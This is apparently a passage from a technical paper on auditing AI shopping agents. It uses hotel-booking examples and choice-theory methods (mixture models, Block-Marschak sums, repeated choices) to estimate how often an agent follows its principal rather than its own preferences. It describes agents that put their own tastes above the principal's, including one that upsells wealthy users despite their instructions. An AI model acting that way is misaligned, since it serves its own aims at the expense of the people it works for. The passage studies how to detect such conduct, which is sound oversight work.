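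Luce rules never rule out an option completely, so they can't provide this kind of evidence. If there are at least as many hotels as types, an assignment always exists, but so do exceptions. To exclude exceptions, Kops and colleagues require that no two separate groups of types have the same combined list of possible choices. Luce rules fail this requirement because every type's list contains every hotel.

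The three hotels are an example, because choices from the full menu can't distinguish indifferent travellers from an equal mix of travellers with weights u and v. If all three groups use the same agent, an auditor who sees only choices from this menu can't work out each group's share, even one who knows every weight.

Kops and colleagues also study types whose choices depend on circumstances the analyst doesn't see. The following example adapts one of theirs and assumes that half of all trips are for work.

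| Type | Books on work trips | Books on holiday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harbour | Park |
| 2 | Station | Park |
| 3 | Garden | Harbour |
| 4 | Garden | Station |

If each type makes up 25% of the choices, each hotel gets 25% of the bookings. The hotels would also get 25% each if types 1 to 4 made up 35%, 15%, 15% and 35% of the choices. Replacing some of type 3 with type 4 moves bookings from the Harbour to the Station, and replacing the same amount of type 2 with type 1 moves them back. If type 4 represents the agent's own preferences, their share of the choices could be anything from 0% to 50%.

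The four types here are all different, but no single circumstance separates them all, because types 3 and 4 make the same choice on work trips and types 1 and 2 make the same choice on holiday. Kops and colleagues prove that one circumstance in which every type chooses differently is enough for generic identification, as long as it sometimes occurs. Test designers may therefore do better to look for one situation in which the agent and every group of travellers want different things than to collect many in which some of them agree.

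### Choosing the number of components

An auditor rarely knows in advance how many sets of preferences a log contains. Chidambaram and colleagues treat the number of annotator types as a setting to tune. Kops and colleagues suggest starting with more types than necessary and merging those that can't be told apart in the data. An auditor can't tell directly from either approach whether a small component is a real preference or just error.

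*Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) addresses this problem for fixed rankings with occasional mistakes. In one example, diners choose among ten dishes. They take frog legs on the menu as the sign of a good chef, so they favour elaborate dishes when frog legs are available and simple ones otherwise. One ranking can explain 47% of their choices on average, two can explain 93%, and a third adds only about three percentage points.

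Two older methods get the number of preference rankings wrong in opposite directions. One picks the single ranking that explains the most choices and treats the other 53% as mistakes. The other picks the smallest number of rankings that explains every choice, which is six. Liang's method assigns a penalty to each ranking and each unexplained choice, then minimises the total. With suitable penalties and enough data, it recovers the true number of rankings with high probability, provided the real preferences differ enough and the mistakes are scattered.

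The method doesn't transfer directly to Luce rules because they give every choice some positive probability, so no choice is strictly unexplained. An auditor could instead check how much each additional component improves predictions of choices not used to fit the model. But an agent's own preferences may govern very few choices. A component with a share of 1% barely improves the fit, so a method that penalises extra components will probably discard it as error, even if it is the one that costs travellers the most.

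Too many components cause the opposite problem, because random mistakes may form a component that the auditor attributes to the agent. Liang recommends checking that the estimated number of preferences stays the same over a range of costs. In an audit, the own share should pass the same check. If the share rises from 5% to 20% when the auditor adds a fourth component, most of the estimate comes from the choice of model.

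## What remains without the logit assumption

In the three-hotel example, the auditor used both the bookings and the assumption that the agent's own rule is a Luce rule to work out that the agent's compliance was exactly one half. Without that assumption, the auditor can usually find only a range for the own share.

### If the agent's own rule can be anything

If the auditor observes ρH and ρAI on every menu but assumes nothing about the shape of ρA, Suleymanov's theorems don't apply, but the possible values of α follow from the mixture equation. For any α below one, subtracting αρH from ρAI and rescaling, as before, gives a candidate for ρA. Its values add up to one on every menu, so it is a valid choice rule exactly when none of them is negative. This requires α to be no larger than ρAI(x,S)/ρH(x,S) for every option x on every menu S. The data therefore allow every α from zero up to the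 smallest of these ratios. The table shows the ratios for the traveller with u = (1, 2/3, 1/3), the agent with v = (1, 2, 3), and a true α of one half.

| Menu | Harbour | Station | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour, Station, Garden | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Harbour, Station | 7/9 | 4/3 | – |
| Harbour, Garden | 2/3 | – | 2 |
| Station, Garden | – | 4/5 | 7/5 |

The smallest ratio is 2/3, so the auditor knows only that the own share is at least 1/3. The traveller books the Harbour half the time from the full menu, so an agent that used her rule in more than two-thirds of its choices would book it more than a third of the time, which this agent does not do.

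The full menu alone gives this limit, and adding the three pairs doesn't tighten it. Under the Luce assumption, adding a single pair was enough to determine α exactly.

The own share has no upper limit, because α = 0 always fits if we set ρA equal to ρAI. The records can prove that an agent departed from its principal's preferences, but without some restriction on ρA they can't prove that it ever followed them.

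The auditor can raise the lower limit on the agent's own share by choosing better menus. The smallest ratio exceeds the true α by (1 − α) times the smallest value of ρA/ρH, so the best menus contain something that the traveller likes and the agent's own rule almost never picks. Suppose the auditor offers the Harbour with five hotels that have the same value as the Garden under both rules. The traveller's rule picks the Harbour 3/8 of the time and the agent's own rule picks it 1/16 of the time, so the agent books it 7/32 of the time. The ratio of 7/32 to 3/8 is 7/12, which raises the lower limit from 33% to 42%.

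Unlike the exact formula, this range also works when the principal doesn't follow a Luce rule. If an agent perfectly copies a principal who violates IIA, the Δ/Φ formula gives a compliance of one half. The ratios behind the range all equal one in that case, so the data are consistent with full compliance. The range also works when compliance varies across menus, because the ratios on each menu limit α on that menu.

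The own share of the agent with weights 9, 4 and 1 was exactly 1 under the Luce assumption, but it could be anything from 0.6 to 1 without that assumption.

### Block-Marschak sums

This range allows some odd rules. If α were 2/3, the agent's own rule would book the Station 27% of the time when the only alternative is the Garden, and 33% of the time when the Harbour is also available. In a random utility model, adding a hotel can't raise the Station's share, because any ranking that puts the Station first among the three hotels also puts it ahead of the Garden. An auditor who assumes that ρA is some random utility model, though not necessarily a Luce rule, can exclude such cases.

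To find out how much this helps, the auditor needs a set of sums that Block and Marschak introduced in 1959. The sum for option x on menu S is

q(x,S) = ρ(x,S) − the total of q(x,T) over all larger menus T that contain S.

The quantity q(x,S) is the probability that everything outside S ranks above x and everything else in S ranks below it. On the full menu, this is the choice probability. For the Station on the menu with the Garden, it is the probability of ranking the Harbour first and the Station second, which is the difference used in Zhao and Xia's proof.

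Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that some random utility model fits the choice probabilities if and only if none of these sums is negative. He also showed that every such model that fits gives the same sums. Choice data therefore determine these sums and nothing more about the rankings.

Because the sums are linear in the choice probabilities, the earlier argument also works with q in place of ρ. The auditor computes the sums for the agent and for the principal, and α can't exceed the smallest ratio between them. With three hotels, the sums for the two-hotel menus are the probabilities of the six rankings.

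| Ranking | Agent | Principal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour, Station, Garden | 1/5 | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| Harbour, Garden, Station | 2/15 | 1/6 | 4/5 |
| Station, Harbour, Garden | 1/6 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Station, Garden, Harbour | 1/6 | 1/12 | 2 |
| Garden, Harbour, Station | 2/15 | 1/10 | 4/3 |
| Garden, Station, Harbour | 1/5 | 1/15 | 3 |

The smallest ratio is now 3/5, and the sums for the other menus don't lower it. The same records therefore support three different conclusions.

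| Assumption about the agent's own rule | Own share |
|---|---|
| None | 1/3 to 1 |
| Some random utility model | 2/5 to 1 |
| A Luce rule | Exactly 1/2 |

Random utility removes only a small part of the range, and nearly all of the precision comes from the Luce rule.

Dropping the logit assumption matters even more with field data. If ρH and ρA can be any random utility models, both might equal ρAI, so every α from zero to one fits the data. The auditor has to learn something about the principal's preferences from another source, or restrict the rankings that the principal and the agent can use.

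### Fishburn's example

Knowing the principal's ranking is enough with three hotels but not with four. With three, the sums give the probability of every ranking, so the auditor could look up the probability of hers. With four, there are 24 rankings but only 17 independent choice probabilities, so the auditor can no longer rely on this method. Peter Fishburn's standard example, from 1998, is the earlier case of two equally likely rankings that field data could not separate.

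Suppose the Harbour and the Station are central, and the Garden and the Park are in the suburbs. The Harbour and the Garden are independent, while the Station and the Park each belong to a chain. The table shows how often two agents use each ranking, followed by every other set of frequencies that gives the same choices, where t can be any number from 0 to 1/2.

| Ranking | Agent E | Agent F | All that fit |
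|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour, Station, Garden, Park | 1/2 | 0 | t |
| Station, Harbour, Park, Garden | 1/2 | 0 | t |
| Harbour, Station, Park, Garden | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 − t |
| Station, Harbour, Garden, Park | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 − t |

Both agents always book a central hotel if one is available, and split their bookings evenly between the two central hotels if both are. If only the two suburban hotels are available, they split their bookings evenly between those. But agent E has one goal that favours independent hotels and another that favours chains, whereas neither of agent F's goals consistently favours either kind.

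Now suppose the auditor knows that the traveller's ranking is Harbour, Station, Garden, Park. Her ranking could account for any share of the choices from 0 to 1/2, so the own share could be anywhere from 1/2 to 1. Even unlimited bookings from all 11 menus wouldn't narrow that range.

Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, explains the failure with a diagram due to Samuel Fiorini. Each ranking is a path through the diagram that starts at the full menu and removes hotels one at a time, from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The Block-Marschak sums give the probability that flows along each step. In Fishburn's example, half of the flow reaches the menu of the Garden and the Park by removing the Harbour and then the Station, and half by removing them in the opposite order. Half then leaves by removing the Garden and half by removing the Park. The sums give the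 size of each flow, but not how the paths into this menu connect to the paths out of it.

The auditor can learn how often the agent prefers the Harbour to the Station and how often it prefers the Garden to the Park, but not how often it holds both preferences at once. The auditor needs that joint frequency to tell whether a single goal lies behind several leanings.

The example also works with unequal weights. If the traveller's ranking accounts for 60% of agent E's choices and the chain-loving one for 40%, a model could fit the same choices while giving her ranking any share from 20% to 60%. At 20%, the agent would use each of agent F's two rankings 40% of the time and never the chain-loving one.

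Turansick notes that the same ambiguity arises for agents with a Luce rule if they are described by rankings. An agent that picks among four hotels completely at random follows a Luce rule with equal weights, which gives each ranking a probability of 1/24. Other random utility models that fit the same choices can give the traveller's ranking any probability from 0 to 1/12. The Luce formula gives 1/24 because it treats the order of the hotels at the top as independent of the order of those below.

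### When the choices settle the matter anyway

Some choice data have only one explanation in terms of rankings. Turansick proved that an explanation is unique if and only if no two of its rankings start with the same group of options but order both that group and the remaining options differently. Agent E's rankings fail this test because both put the central hotels first but order the hotels within each area differently.

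If the traveller and the agent disagreed only about the central hotels, the explanation would be unique, and the traveller's share would be the frequency with which the agent picks the Harbour over the Station. The explanation would also be unique if the agent's ranking were the exact reverse of hers, because the two rankings would never start with the same group.

So complete opposition is easier to measure than an agent's leaning within each category, but such a leaning seems more likely in practice. A shopping agent may well agree with its principal that four-star hotels are better than three-star ones and still favour a chain at both levels. Kireyev found that many models do prefer chains to comparable independents.

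The auditor can run the test on any explanation that fits the choices, without first searching for others, and needs to examine only four options at a time. If the choices from menus of up to four options have a unique explanation, that explanation also predicts the choices from all larger menus.

The auditor can't learn which rankings the agent uses without also learning how often it uses them, because Turansick showed that if the frequencies are ambiguous, the list of rankings is too. The test can't succeed when there are at least four options and all rankings are possible, as they are with any Luce principal. The test is therefore most useful when the principal knows what she wants and the agent applies a few fixed criteria.

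### Two fixed rankings

An auditor could instead assume from the start that the agent uses only two rankings, one for each goal. This is Manzini and Mariotti's dual random utility model. As noted earlier, unless the agent uses the two rankings equally often, choice data in this model leave only one thing unresolved, which is which ranking belongs to which goal.

In the 60/40 version of agent E, the agent picks the Harbour over the Station and the Garden over the Park 60% of the time each. If there are only two rankings, the same one must favour both the Harbour and the Garden. An auditor who knows that the traveller prefers the Harbour can then conclude that her share is 60% and the own share is 40%. If there could be any number of rankings, the own share could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. At 50/50, the auditor can't tell which preferences belong to the same ranking, even if there are only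 two, so Fishburn's ambiguity returns.

Unlike a large mixture, this model is easy to reject. Under it, the agent can book at most two different hotels from one menu, however many times the auditor repeats the menu. Across all menus, its choice probabilities can take only four values, here 0%, 40%, 60% and 100%.

The booking frequencies must also be consistent across menus. Manzini and Mariotti show that if the agent books the Harbour 60% of the time from each of two menus, it must also book it 60% of the time from the combined menu. If it books the Harbour 60% of the time from one menu and 40% from the other, a different ranking puts the Harbour first on each menu, so the agent must never book it from the combined menu. When the two rankings have unequal shares, choice data fit the model exactly when they meet these two conditions and adding options never makes an existing option more likely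 to be chosen.

Manzini and Mariotti also let the shares vary from menu to menu, as they might if an agent deferred less to the traveller when the list of hotels was long. An auditor can then no longer use choice probabilities to link preferences across menus, so the rankings can be identified only as well as when the shares are equal. But an auditor who already knows both rankings can calculate compliance on each menu where the agent's and traveller's favourites differ, because it equals the share of bookings that go to the traveller's favourite.

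The assumption of fixed rankings is most plausible for a very consistent language model. It is less plausible for a human principal, since most of the people Agranov and Ortoleva studied changed their answers to identical questions. If the agent imitates that variation, its bookings will reflect more than two rankings, and the auditor will have to reject the two-ranking model even if there are only two goals.

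### Preferences along one scale

A traveller and her agent might differ mainly in how much they are willing to spend. *Single-Crossing Random Utility Models* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu, 2017) studies rankings that can be arranged along a scale like this one. The analyst first orders the options, for example from cheapest to most expensive. The rankings must then form a sequence in which each pair of options switches places at most once, always in favour of the option later in the order. As the rankings move from thrift to luxury, the Station may overtake the Harbour, but it can't fall behind again.

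This assumption makes the rankings and their probabilities unique, and it allows more than two rankings. With four hotels, a sequence can contain up to seven rankings, so both the traveller's preferences and the agent's could vary from one choice to the next.

But the answer can depend on how the auditor orders the options. Turansick applies the model to Fishburn's example, in which both pairs of rankings fit the choices perfectly. Only the contested comparisons matter, which are the Harbour against the Station and the Garden against the Park. If the auditor orders the hotels by loyalty points, the independent hotel comes before the chain hotel in each area. The only single-crossing explanation is then agent E's, and the traveller's ranking accounts for half the choices.

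If the auditor orders the hotels by price instead, and the Harbour is cheaper than the Station but the Park is cheaper than the Garden, only agent F's rankings satisfy the condition. The traveller's ranking then accounts for none of the choices, and the own share rises from 1/2 to 1. The auditor can't tell from the bookings which order is right, and would need separate evidence that price or loyalty points drive the choices.

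Even with the correct order, the auditor has to decide which part of the sequence belongs to the traveller. If her preferences are always thriftier than the agent's own, the sequence has a clear dividing point. If their ranges overlap, some rankings could come from either of them, and the model gives the total frequency of those rankings without splitting it between the traveller and the agent.

### How many rankings the choices can separate

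An auditor might try to list all the rankings that the traveller or the agent could plausibly use, and exclude the rest. With n options, choices from all the menus can identify the shares of the listed rankings only if the list has at most (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 rankings (Chambers and Turansick, 2025, *The limits of identification in discrete choice*).

| Options | All rankings | Longest identified list | Longest single-crossing sequence |
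|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 11 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 | 37 |
| 18 | About 6.4 quadrillion | 2,097,154 | 154 |

The limit comes from counting equations. Four hotels give 17 independent choice probabilities, which can determine the shares of at most 18 rankings because the shares add up to one. With 18 hotels, the auditor would have to rule out all but about one in three billion rankings in advance. Even a short list of rankings doesn't guarantee that the choice probabilities determine the shares, since Fishburn's example needs only four.

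Chambers and Turansick give a condition that guarantees the auditor can identify each ranking's share. Every part of the list, including the whole list, must contain a ranking with its own Block-Marschak sum, meaning a sum to which no other ranking in that part contributes. The auditor reads that ranking's share from the sum, subtracts it, and repeats this with the remaining rankings. The shares can still be identified for some lists that fail this condition, but the auditor then has to solve for several shares at once.

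For example, suppose the auditor can rule out the ranking Station, Harbour, Garden, Park, one of the four in Fishburn's example. Of the remaining three, only the traveller's ranking places the Garden above the Park, so her share is the frequency with which the agent picks the Garden over the Park, which is one half. Reliably ruling out a ranking can do more to identify her share than any number of further bookings.

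That fact has to be right. If the agent does use the excluded ranking, the auditor will count each Garden booking that results as obedience. For agent F, whose choices never follow the traveller's ranking, the auditor would report a compliance of one half.

The limit applies only to lists fixed in advance. Dual random utility avoids it by allowing any ranking but no more than two at a time. Turansick describes another such model, proposed by Honda in 2021, which has one true ranking and requires every other ranking to differ from it only in the position of one option. Honda intended it to describe cravings, but it could also describe an agent that normally follows the traveller's ranking and occasionally moves one favoured hotel to the top. It would not describe a preference for a whole chain, because that would move several hotels at once.

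### Using risk and prices

Options with more structure, such as lotteries, can also remove the ambiguity. In 2006, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that choices between lotteries identify the distribution of preferences if every preference in it satisfies expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. According to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026), Jay Lu later extended the result to choosers who form their own beliefs about probabilities and to choosers who judge each option by its worst plausible expected outcome.

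An auditor could therefore test an agent with risky options, such as a cheap room that the hotel might cancel. But three-quarters of the subjects in *Should I State or Should I Show?* made choices that conflict with expected utility, and the uniqueness result may not hold under a weaker assumption. Turansick reports that uniqueness fails when Lin (2020) replaces the central axiom of expected utility with a weaker one called betweenness.

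Prices may be easier to use. A 2021 result by Yang, which Turansick also describes, restores uniqueness when each option has a price and the chooser's preferences are quasi-linear. This means that each hotel is worth a certain amount of money to the chooser, who books the one with the largest difference between value and price. In Fishburn's example, no suburban hotel ever competes with a central one, so the auditor can't connect the two disagreements. A large enough discount on the Garden would make it compete with the Harbour, and a single booking would then depend on both. Quasi-linearity is a fairly natural assumption for a one-night booking but less so for purchases that take up much of the principal's budget.

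### Choosing an answer by convention

The auditor could also accept that several explanations fit and use a fixed rule to select one. Suleymanov proposed such a rule in a 2024 paper, before the work on alignment. According to *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), the rule selects exactly one distribution over rankings without excluding any choices that random utility can explain. The selected distribution is "branching-independent", meaning that once we know which options are at the top, their order doesn't help predict the order of the rest.

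In Fishburn's example, this gives each of the four rankings, including the traveller's, 25% of the choices. That is halfway between the lowest and highest possible shares for the traveller's ranking, but the bookings fit every other share in that range equally well.

Branching independence is a particularly awkward convention for an audit because it sets to zero the correlation that is the main sign of an agent having two separate goals. If an agent sometimes serves a traveller who likes independent hotels and otherwise follows its own taste for chains, its choices will be correlated. When it picks the independent hotel in the centre, it would also have picked the independent one in the suburbs. To measure this correlation, the auditor would need two choices known to come from the same draw.

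## Changing the principal and linking repeated choices

An auditor can give the same software agent a new principal and decide how many choices it makes in one session, whereas a researcher studying human agents usually has to accept those agents' existing clients. The auditor can use either kind of control to find the own share without assuming a Luce rule.

### Two principals and one menu

Suppose the agent serves one traveller with choice rule ρH1 and then another with ρH2. If its compliance and its own rule stay the same, its choice probabilities are

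ρAI1(x,S) = αρH1(x,S) + (1 − α)ρA(x,S),

ρAI2(x,S) = αρH2(x,S) + (1 − α)ρA(x,S).

The last term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when the auditor subtracts one from the other. This leaves

α = [ρAI1(x,S) − ρAI2(x,S)] ÷ [ρH1(x,S) − ρH2(x,S)].

On the menu with just the Harbour and the Station, the first traveller, with weights 3 and 2, picks the Harbour 3/5 of the time, and her agent books it 7/15 of the time. A second traveller picks it 1/3 of the time, and the agent books it for her 1/3 of the time. The travellers' rates differ by 4/15 and the agent's booking rates by 2/15, so α is (2/15)/(4/15) = 1/2. Subtracting the first traveller's part of the mixture, as before, shows that the agent's own rule picks the Harbour 1/3 of the time.

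Neither traveller's record would have been enough on its own. On this menu, the first record is consistent with any α from 0 to 7/9. The second, in which the traveller and the agent match exactly, is consistent with every α.

The derivation does not rely on a logit formula or a violation of IIA, so a menu of two options is enough. It also works when the principals themselves violate IIA. An agent that perfectly copies two such principals gets a compliance of 1, whereas the Δ/Φ formula gave one half.

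Changing the principal also separates a fully compliant agent from one that matched the first principal only because it shared her tastes, which the laboratory theorem could not do. The fully compliant agent follows the new principal completely, while the other follows the new principal only to the extent that it is compliant.

Suleymanov allows for synthetic principals in the laboratory. The simplest pair is one who always wants the Harbour and one who never does. The denominator is then 1, so α is the difference between the agent's two booking rates. If the agent books the Harbour 80% of the time for the first and 30% for the second, α is one half, and under its own rule the agent books it 60% of the time. Gupta gave each model customers with four different sets of weights. Having the model choose from identical options for all four kinds of customer would give α without assuming, as before,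 that wrong choices were random picks. Principals who differ this much also make the ratio more precise for a given number of choices.

### Testing the ratio

Across principals, the agent's probability of booking the Harbour should be a linear function of the principal's probability of picking it, with slope α. Data from two principals determine the line, and data from a third can test it. If a third traveller picks the Harbour 4/5 of the time, the line above predicts that the agent books it 17/30 of the time (57%). If the agent instead books it 67% of the time, the first and third travellers give an α of 1, which differs from the line's slope, so compliance or the agent's own rule must have changed between principals.

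With three hotels on the menu, two principals are enough for a test, because every hotel must give the same ratio. Suppose the second traveller's weights are 1, 2 and 1.

| Full menu | Harbour | Station | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| First traveller | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second traveller | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Agent, for the first | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent, for the second | 5/24 | 5/12 | 3/8 |
| Ratio of the differences | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

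Some agents would pass these tests even though the model is wrong. Suppose compliance is only 1/4, but the agent's own rule also shifts towards each principal, by a third as much as the principals differ. The slope is then 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, and the line is still straight. The ratio measures the agent's whole response to its principal, and only what stays put counts as the agent's own. (An agent that blended two goals within each choice would also respond, but generally along a curve.)

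### Human principals who choose only once or twice

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, each person faced each problem only once. With data like these, comparing the agent's choices across principals makes compliance look much too low.

Suppose half of all travellers pick the Harbour 3/5 of the time, the other half pick it 1/3 of the time, and α is one half. The agent then picks the Harbour only 3.6 percentage points more often for travellers who pick it for themselves than for travellers who pick the Station. The gap is small because one choice is weak evidence of which kind of traveller made it.

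The auditor can measure this weakness from a second choice by each traveller. Travellers who first picked the Harbour are 7.1 percentage points more likely to pick it the second time than those who first picked the Station. Dividing 3.6 by 7.1 gives about one half, which is the correct compliance, even though the auditor hasn't measured any individual's ρH.

This requires that a traveller's second choice doesn't depend on her first, and that the agent sees neither choice. Many of Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects deliberately varied their answers when a question was repeated consecutively, so the auditor should ask other questions between repeats.

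### Agents that treat principals differently

The assumption that α and v stay fixed is strong, because an agent may learn much more about its principal than her taste in hotels. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial delegation" for an agent that recommends more expensive options to users it infers to be wealthy, even if they ask it not to.

Suppose the Harbour is the more expensive hotel and the first traveller is wealthier than the second. The agent's compliance is one half, but under its own rule it books the Harbour half the time for the first traveller and a third of the time for the second. Overall, it books the Harbour 11/20 of the time for the first and 1/3 for the second. The ratio is 13/16, so the auditor would report an own share of 19% instead of 50%. The auditor would mistake upselling to the wealthy for compliance because the wealthier traveller also likes the expensive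 hotel.

With synthetic principals, the auditor can vary wealth and preferences separately. Two principals with the same preferences but different wealth should get the same bookings. If they don't, the difference measures how much wealth changes the agent's behaviour, and the auditor can calculate α from principals of equal wealth.

### Changing how often the agent complies

Econometricians call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction, meaning that something changes one part of a model but not another. A new principal changes one component of the mixture but not the other component or the shares. *Partial identification of finite mixtures in econometric models* (Henry, Kitamura and Salanié, 2014) studies the reverse case, in which something changes the shares but neither component. One of its examples is geography, which may affect how common each type of person is without affecting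 what any type wants.

For an AI agent, the equivalent might be an instruction to follow the traveller's wishes more strictly, if the instruction changes α but not u or v. The auditor then needs no data on the traveller's own choices. In this example, an agent chooses from the full menu under three instructions.

| Instruction | Harbour | Station | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
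| Strict | 5/12 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Loose | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

The change between any two rows equals the change in α multiplied by the difference between ρH and ρA. The strict instruction moves 1/12 of the bookings from the Garden to the Harbour, and the loose one moves 1/12 the other way. The strict instruction therefore raised compliance by as much as the loose one lowered it, though the auditor doesn't yet know by how much.

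Both unknown rules must have a 1/3 probability of booking the Station, because its share never changes, so they differ only in how they divide the rest. The traveller's rule must have at least as high a probability of booking the Harbour as the agent does under the strict instruction, which puts it between 5/12 and 2/3. For the agent's own rule, that probability must be between 0 and 1/4. Under the usual instruction, α could then be anything from 1/5 to 4/5. Henry and colleagues prove that a two-component mixture of this kind always leaves two numbers unknown, which here are the two rules' probabilities of booking the Harbour.

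This calculation already relies on knowing that the strict instruction raises compliance. Knowing this also rules out swapping the two labels, because the traveller's rule must be the one whose share rises. An auditor who has used Suleymanov's field theorem to find two sets of weights can therefore tell which set is the principal's by repeating the exercise under a stricter instruction.

The range shrinks to a single value if each rule sometimes books an option that the other never books. If the traveller's rule never booked the Garden and the agent's own rule never booked the Harbour, each would book its favourite 2/3 of the time, and α would be exactly one half under the usual instruction. *Inference on two component mixtures under tail restrictions* (Jochmans, Henry and Salanié, 2021) uses a similar idea for outcomes measured on a scale, such as the price paid. If one rule accounts for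 nearly all the cheapest bookings and the other for nearly all the most expensive ones, two instructions are enough.

Changing the instructions can also show how many components there are. In the example, the strict and loose instructions change the bookings in exactly opposite directions, as they must if there are only two components. Henry and colleagues show that the number of components is one more than the number of linearly independent changes, provided there are enough instructions and options to reveal every component. If a third instruction moved bookings to the Station, either there would be a third component or the instruction would have changed one of the rules.

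### Two choices from one draw

Kitamura and Laage (2018) note in *Nonparametric Analysis of Finite Mixtures* that methods that assume nothing about the shape of the components often need either an exclusion restriction or several observations of the same individual. For an AI agent, these observations could come from one episode, such as a single conversation in which it books several hotels. The Luce Alignment Model describes single choices, so it allows the agent to draw its aim either separately for each booking or once per episode, which would link the bookings.

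Agents E and F in Fishburn's example make identical choices on every menu, but linked bookings can tell them apart. Suppose each agent books one central hotel and one suburban hotel per episode, using the same goal for both. Agent E has one goal that favors independents and another that favors chains, so it books two independents in half of its episodes and two chains in the other half, while agent F always books one independent and one chain.

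Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, first use the same pair of mixtures as evidence that unlinked comparisons can fail. They then assume that each observation contains several comparisons from one component.

Two linked choices are enough for agents E and F because their goals are fixed rankings, but more are needed when the rules are themselves random. The table compares three agents that choose repeatedly between the Harbour and the Station. The first draws its aim once per episode, with α = 1/2, and books the Harbour with probability 3/5 under the traveller's rule and 1/3 under its own. The second also draws once per episode, but with α = 1/5 and probabilities of 11/15 and 2/5. The third is like the first, except that it draws a new aim for every booking.

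| Probability of booking | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Harbour, in one choice | 46.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| The Harbour both times, in two choices | 23.6% | 23.6% | 21.8% |
| The Harbour every time, in three choices | 12.7% | 13.0% | 10.2% |

Two choices show that the first two agents keep their aims, but not that their own shares are 50% and 80%. The third choice distinguishes the two agents.

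### Solving for the aims

Let m1, m2 and m3 be the probabilities in one agent's column, and let p and q be the probabilities of booking the Harbour under the two aims. Then m1 is αp + (1 − α)q, and m2 and m3 are the same averages with the squares and cubes of p and q. It follows that

p + q = (m3 − m1m2) ÷ (m2 − m1²),

pq = (p + q)m1 − m2.

For the first agent, m1 = 7/15, m2 = 53/225 and m3 = 427/3375. The sum of p and q is 14/15 and their product is 1/5, so they are 3/5 and 1/3. Since m1 is halfway between them, α is 1/2.

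If the agent draws a new aim for each booking, the bookings are independent. Then m2 = m1² and m3 = m1³, and the formula for p + q becomes zero divided by zero. The probability of any sequence of bookings follows from the single-choice probabilities, so the auditor learns nothing more by grouping bookings into episodes than by looking at them one at a time.

Bookings can be correlated within episodes even if the agent has no lasting aim. Anything that stays the same within an episode but varies between episodes, including the wording of the task, produces this correlation. The auditor should therefore keep the prompt and the principal constant while measuring it.

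### Why three choices are usually enough

The three choices can also come from different menus, such as pairs of hotels in three cities. Each menu adds two unknowns, one probability under each aim, and α is one more. With T choices, there are therefore 2T + 1 unknowns and 2ᵀ − 1 independent probabilities. Kasahara and Shimotsu use this count to explain an earlier result by Peter Hall and Xiao-Hua Zhou in their 2006 working paper, *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*.

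| Choices per episode | Unknowns | Independent probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Joseph Kruskal's theorem on three-way tables shows when the solution is unique. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, apply it to mixtures in which the observations are independent once the hidden class, here the agent's aim, is known. For two aims, three choices identify everything up to the label swap if α is strictly between 0 and 1 and the two rules differ on all three menus. If the rules agree on one menu, that choice carries no information about the aim, and the auditor has only two informative choices.

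Neither rule has to be a Luce rule or even a random utility model. Kops and colleagues use Kruskal's theorem in the same way. With several linked occasions, an auditor can recover the shares of the types and how often each type chooses each option, which a single menu did not reveal.

More aims usually require longer episodes. Allman and colleagues show that when each choice is between two hotels, five choices per episode are generically sufficient to separate three or four aims, and seven are generically sufficient for five to eight. Four are not enough for three aims. They give 15 independent probabilities for 14 unknowns, but Leo Goodman found that infinitely many solutions still fit. Larger menus can reduce the number of choices needed. Three choices from menus of three hotels can separate three aims, such as those of two groups of travellers and the agent.

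Oh and Shah show how to calculate the aims when each is a Luce rule. They score every comparison +1 or −1, depending on which option wins, and average the products of scores for pairs and triples of comparisons in the same episode. From these averages they calculate each component's share and its probabilities for each pair of options, and then its weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that the method can't work with unlinked comparisons, even with infinite data, because there are no products to average.

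The method also excludes a case that matters in an audit, the adversarial agent for which v is exactly proportional to 1/u. Each expected score under this agent's own rule is the negative of the score under the traveller's. The products for pairs of comparisons are therefore the same under both aims, which violates a condition that Oh and Shah impose. Kruskal's theorem still applies, so the agent is identified, but the auditor needs a different method to find its weights.

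### When one booking affects the next

An agent that can see its earlier bookings may repeat a hotel chain for consistency, or avoid it for variety. Its bookings are then not independent, even given the aim. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) deals with dependence on the previous choice by using six choices per episode. The analyst selects episodes in which the first, third and fifth choices are all the same. In these episodes, the second, fourth and sixth choices are independent given the aim, so the argument for three choices applies to them.

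Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found a gap in this argument. The argument recovers the rules separately for each possible earlier choice, but it doesn't match each rule after a Harbour booking to the rule after a Station booking that belongs to the same aim. They close the gap by also using the probabilities of moving from one hotel to another, which requires only four choices. If each choice depends on the previous two, they need five, and so on.

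A language model may respond to everything in the conversation, not just the last few bookings. An experimenter can avoid this by copying the conversation after the agent has settled on an aim and asking for each booking in a separate copy. This works only if the copied text determines the aim, since otherwise the agent could pick a new aim in each copy.

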